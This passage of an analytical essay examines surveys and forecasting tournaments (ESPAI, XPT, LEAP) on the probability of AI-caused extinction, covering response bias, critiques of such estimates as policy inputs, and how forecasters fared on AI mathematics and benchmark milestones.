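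He considers a ratio of three, or even two, implausible for a survey presented as about progress in AI. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most, and he would expect researchers' opinions to make no more difference than that. A ratio of 1.5 would reduce 40% to 31%, or raise it to 50% if unworried researchers had been the more likely to respond. On any of these assumptions, a substantial minority of AI researchers still gives at least 10%.

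The 5% median is more sensitive to who replied. By the same formula, it would fall below 5% if people who gave 5% or more had been only 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else. That requires response rates of about 17% in one half of the field and 13% in the other, which is well within the range Christiano finds believable. The survey is therefore better evidence that many researchers see a serious risk than that most put it at 5% or more.

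### Respondents who had barely thought about it

Grace's best reply to the charge of selection is that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the same as for the whole sample. When asked how much they had thought about the subject, these respondents chose either "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", or "a little", for people who had come across it in conversation a few times. Worry about AI risk is unlikely to have led them to take the survey.

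Excluding the enthusiasts gives a similar result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. Even if all of them gave at least 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, so did 53% of the remaining respondents. Campaigners for AI safety therefore didn't create the 5% median. Excluding enthusiasts does less to rule out the opposite problem, because it doesn't add the answers of sceptics who declined to take the survey.

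Critics can use the same finding to argue that the answers are guesses. If people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same median as the whole field, the number can hardly depend on much analysis. Christiano, who defends the survey, considers this lack of analysis a much bigger complication than nonresponse. He thinks typical machine-learning researchers haven't thought very seriously about AI's impacts, but that their "intuitive reaction" is to find a range of bad outcomes plausible. Such a reaction is still an opinion, but it is less stable and less informed than the phrase "experts estimate" suggests.

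According to Grace and colleagues, 1,113 respondents had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, and 621 had given it little or very little. The more thoughtful group's median on extinction was somewhat higher, at 9%. The team probably swapped two of this group's figures in one table, where 71% put more than 10% on an "extremely bad" outcome and 41% put more than 10% on an "extremely good" one. Among those who had thought little, 34% put more than 10% on the bad outcome. The 71% can't be right, because the two groups would then contain nearly everyone in the survey who gave the bad outcome 10% or more, leaving almost nobody among the 900 or so people in between. With 41% for the bad outcome, the table agrees with the other results.

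Answers given in words avoid the problems with percentages, and they suggest real but moderate concern. In 2023, 70% of respondents said that society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. And 54% said that the problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that advanced AI may deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", was very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 55% attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

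A separate 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked whether respondents agreed with a statement instead of asking for a probability. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is close to ESPAI's 38%, although "plausible" could mean almost any probability and only about 5% of the linguists in the target population took part.

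## Whether the opinions deserve weight as forecasts

A sincere, carefully considered opinion can still be worthless as a forecast. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should treat every published estimate of extinction risk from AI this way. They object to a government restricting people's freedom because of a number it can't justify to those people, but not to academics making such estimates or companies using them. One example they give is limits on releasing AI models openly, which would burden some people far more than others.

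### Where a probability could come from

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing similar past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Past cases work for car insurers, who have records of many similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

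A theory can sometimes support a forecast when there are no past cases to count. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike big enough to end civilisation, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and politics, for which no comparable model exists. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if those estimates are right, they don't show how likely people are to lose control of such an AI.

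Narayanan and Kapoor describe probabilities based on judgement as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They accept that the lack of past cases is a matter of degree, and governments already have to assess other dangers with few precedents, such as nuclear escalation. Forecasters who defend explicit probabilities add that someone who declines to give a number and calls a risk "negligible" is still making a forecast, in a word that readers will interpret differently. But people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, counted herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

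### Why a track record doesn't settle it

A good track record might justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain a number, except when the event is rare. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probabilities of the events they forecast, which are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

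F is better than G, but their scores are nearly equal. Their forecasts differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and G's average penalty on those events is small. With a floor of ε = 0.01, the difference in their average logarithmic scores is on the order of ε², or 0.0001. Luck moves each forecaster's average score by about √(0.1/*N*) over *N* events. The effect of luck becomes smaller than the difference only when *N* is on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, *N* has to be on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

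These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events and few of the events are rare. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. A test using only rare events would need even fewer. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but G's forecasts imply only a 5% chance of that. So we can detect overestimates of rare events when there are hundreds of comparable cases. Extinction from AI has none, so the practical conclusion still holds.

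Averaging many people's answers doesn't remove an error they all share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers share one, because many entered the field believing that AI would change the world and now work among people who agree. They conclude that aggregate numbers from surveys of researchers are "misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers", and they name ESPAI as a notable example. They acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. Judging the forecasts' accuracy, however, requires considering bias in both directions, and people who build a technology for a living may well be inclined to think it safe.

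### Distrusting the figure or ignoring the risk

If an estimate is unreliable, the true risk could be higher or lower. If an official thinks the real figure is equally likely to be 5% or 0.01%, the average is about 2.5%, which is half the 5% estimate but still a large risk. To ignore it, the official would need some positive reason to believe that the risk is tiny.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that with billions of lives at stake, this kind of calculation could seem to justify stopping AI development over even a 1% risk. They think it would be very unwise to make such a decision on so little evidence. The unreliability of the forecasts wouldn't be enough to support their conclusion without their principle about the burden of proof, which concerns the legitimate use of power.

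They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader commenting under the essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate, and thought policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

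Grace argues for listening to researchers because many of them do worry and because policy is based on guesses anyway. She doesn't ask officials to act on the exact numbers in either argument. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she recommends urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problems the numbers indicate.

Grace therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the figure is unreliable, but disagrees that officials should ignore it. She has the better argument on the second point, because many people who know the technology well take the danger seriously. That is a good reason to investigate it, though not enough to justify a ban.

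### Four months of debate

ESPAI respondents answer in minutes, and more thought might produce better forecasts. The XPT, a forecasting tournament on extinction risks, gave participants four months in 2022 to make forecasts and debate them in four stages. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term questions) and 89 experts took part. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. On long-term questions, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

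Grace and colleagues give these results for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| Experts on nuclear or biological risk | 2% | 1–4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.1–0.75% |

People also disagreed widely within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave answers too close to zero to show on the chart. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid for persuasion. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

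The AI experts' 3% is close to the 5% that ESPAI respondents gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years, and it ought to be somewhat lower because the XPT figure covers extinction alone and a shorter period. People who volunteer for a long tournament on existential risk are unlikely to be typical researchers, but the similarity suggests that the ESPAI median isn't just the result of rushed answers. It also suggests that more time wouldn't settle the question. After hearing each other's arguments for months, the AI experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of eight, so at least one of their medians must be badly wrong.

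### The XPT's short-term forecasts

The XPT also asked about nearer events, and the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with events. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability they gave to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

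| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on AI but expected too much progress in climate technology. Their median forecast was that direct air capture plants would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. If so, it is more surprising that the AI experts underestimated progress in AI.

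Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who insists on using an extinction estimate should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in the past. The XPT's short-term results don't support that preference.

The results support averaging forecasts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat a simple prediction of no change, but it didn't beat an extrapolation of the current trend. On the AI questions, though, most people erred in the same direction, so averaging couldn't correct the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this problem of shared bias, although here the bias led people to underestimate AI's abilities.

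### ESPAI's milestones and the unsolved problem

ESPAI respondents also seem to have underestimated AI in mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing unsolved problem by 2050, according to Grace and colleagues. The question described an AI that is given a list of such problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". The milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to.

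AI has since helped solve two Millennium Prize problems, the more famous being the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is correct, but it involved too much human guidance to meet the survey's condition.

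A proof from September 2026 comes closer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Another model then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form a computer could check.

The agents did rely heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. That hardly violates the condition, since human mathematicians use earlier work too. But OpenAI's staff also chose the problem, after hearing rumours of a rival team's success, and tried groups of agents on related problems. Tristan Buckmaster, a member of the rival team, appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from his unpublished work. If they did, the condition may not have been met,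 but a date of 2050 would still look far too late.

The respondents also got the order of events wrong. They expected AI to write a novel good enough for the New York Times best-seller list 20 years before it solved such a problem. If September's proof counts, AI would have had to be able to write that novel in 2006 for the 20-year gap to be right.

It is less clear whether a related milestone has been met. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that AI would routinely produce theorems worthy of top journals by 2045. Under the survey's definition, AI must work autonomously and think up the theorems as well as prove them. Quanta Magazine reports that language models have proved results across many areas of mathematics since the early summer of 2026, but many of those results answered questions that people had already asked.

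One early success doesn't refute a forecast of 50% by 2050, because that forecast allows some chance of success by 2026. Checking now may also make the respondents' forecasts look too late overall. Most of the dates they gave in 2023 are still in the future, and for those milestones the only misses we can observe yet are early arrivals. For example, they gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model unaided, and they gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2027, that will be only weak evidence about whether 10% was right.

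### The 2026 expert panel

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts. Narayanan is a co-author, which is consistent with his essay, in which he and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build up a record on them. They warn, however, that the definition of a milestone matters. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of human–machine "intelligence parity" before 2040, but its question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

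LEAP instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the work it can do. A commercially available system has to outperform a strong professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

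The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone isn't reached this century. Including it would move the experts' 50% date to roughly the late 2050s, later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI, even though LEAP's milestone excludes physical work and allows machines to cost more than people. The questions and respondents differ too much for this gap to show that researchers now expect slower progress, but it does show that 2047 isn't a settled expert view.

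Experts in the same survey also forecast the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such tasks took 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the median expert expected in 2026 had happened by early May.

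LEAP also repeats some questions with the same participants. Nine months after they first rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, 74% gave an answer within one level of their original one. This suggests fairly stable opinions, although the average answer was near level 8 both times and two answers can easily fall within one level of each other by chance.

### From capabilities to extinction

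Better forecasts of what AI can do wouldn't necessarily lead to better forecasts of extinction, which also depends on whether people lose control of powerful AI or misuse it, and whether anyone can stop the resulting disaster. Predicting mathematics results and software benchmarks doesn't test judgement about any of this. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks.

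The risk estimate does depend on how fast AI capabilities improve. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts how likely AI is to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise their overall risk estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%. An error of that size about capabilities would change the estimate by less than a factor of two, whereas informed people's estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

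Forecasters also have to guess how governments will respond. Some LEAP participants expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates depend on governments acting, so they aren't a reason for governments to do nothing.
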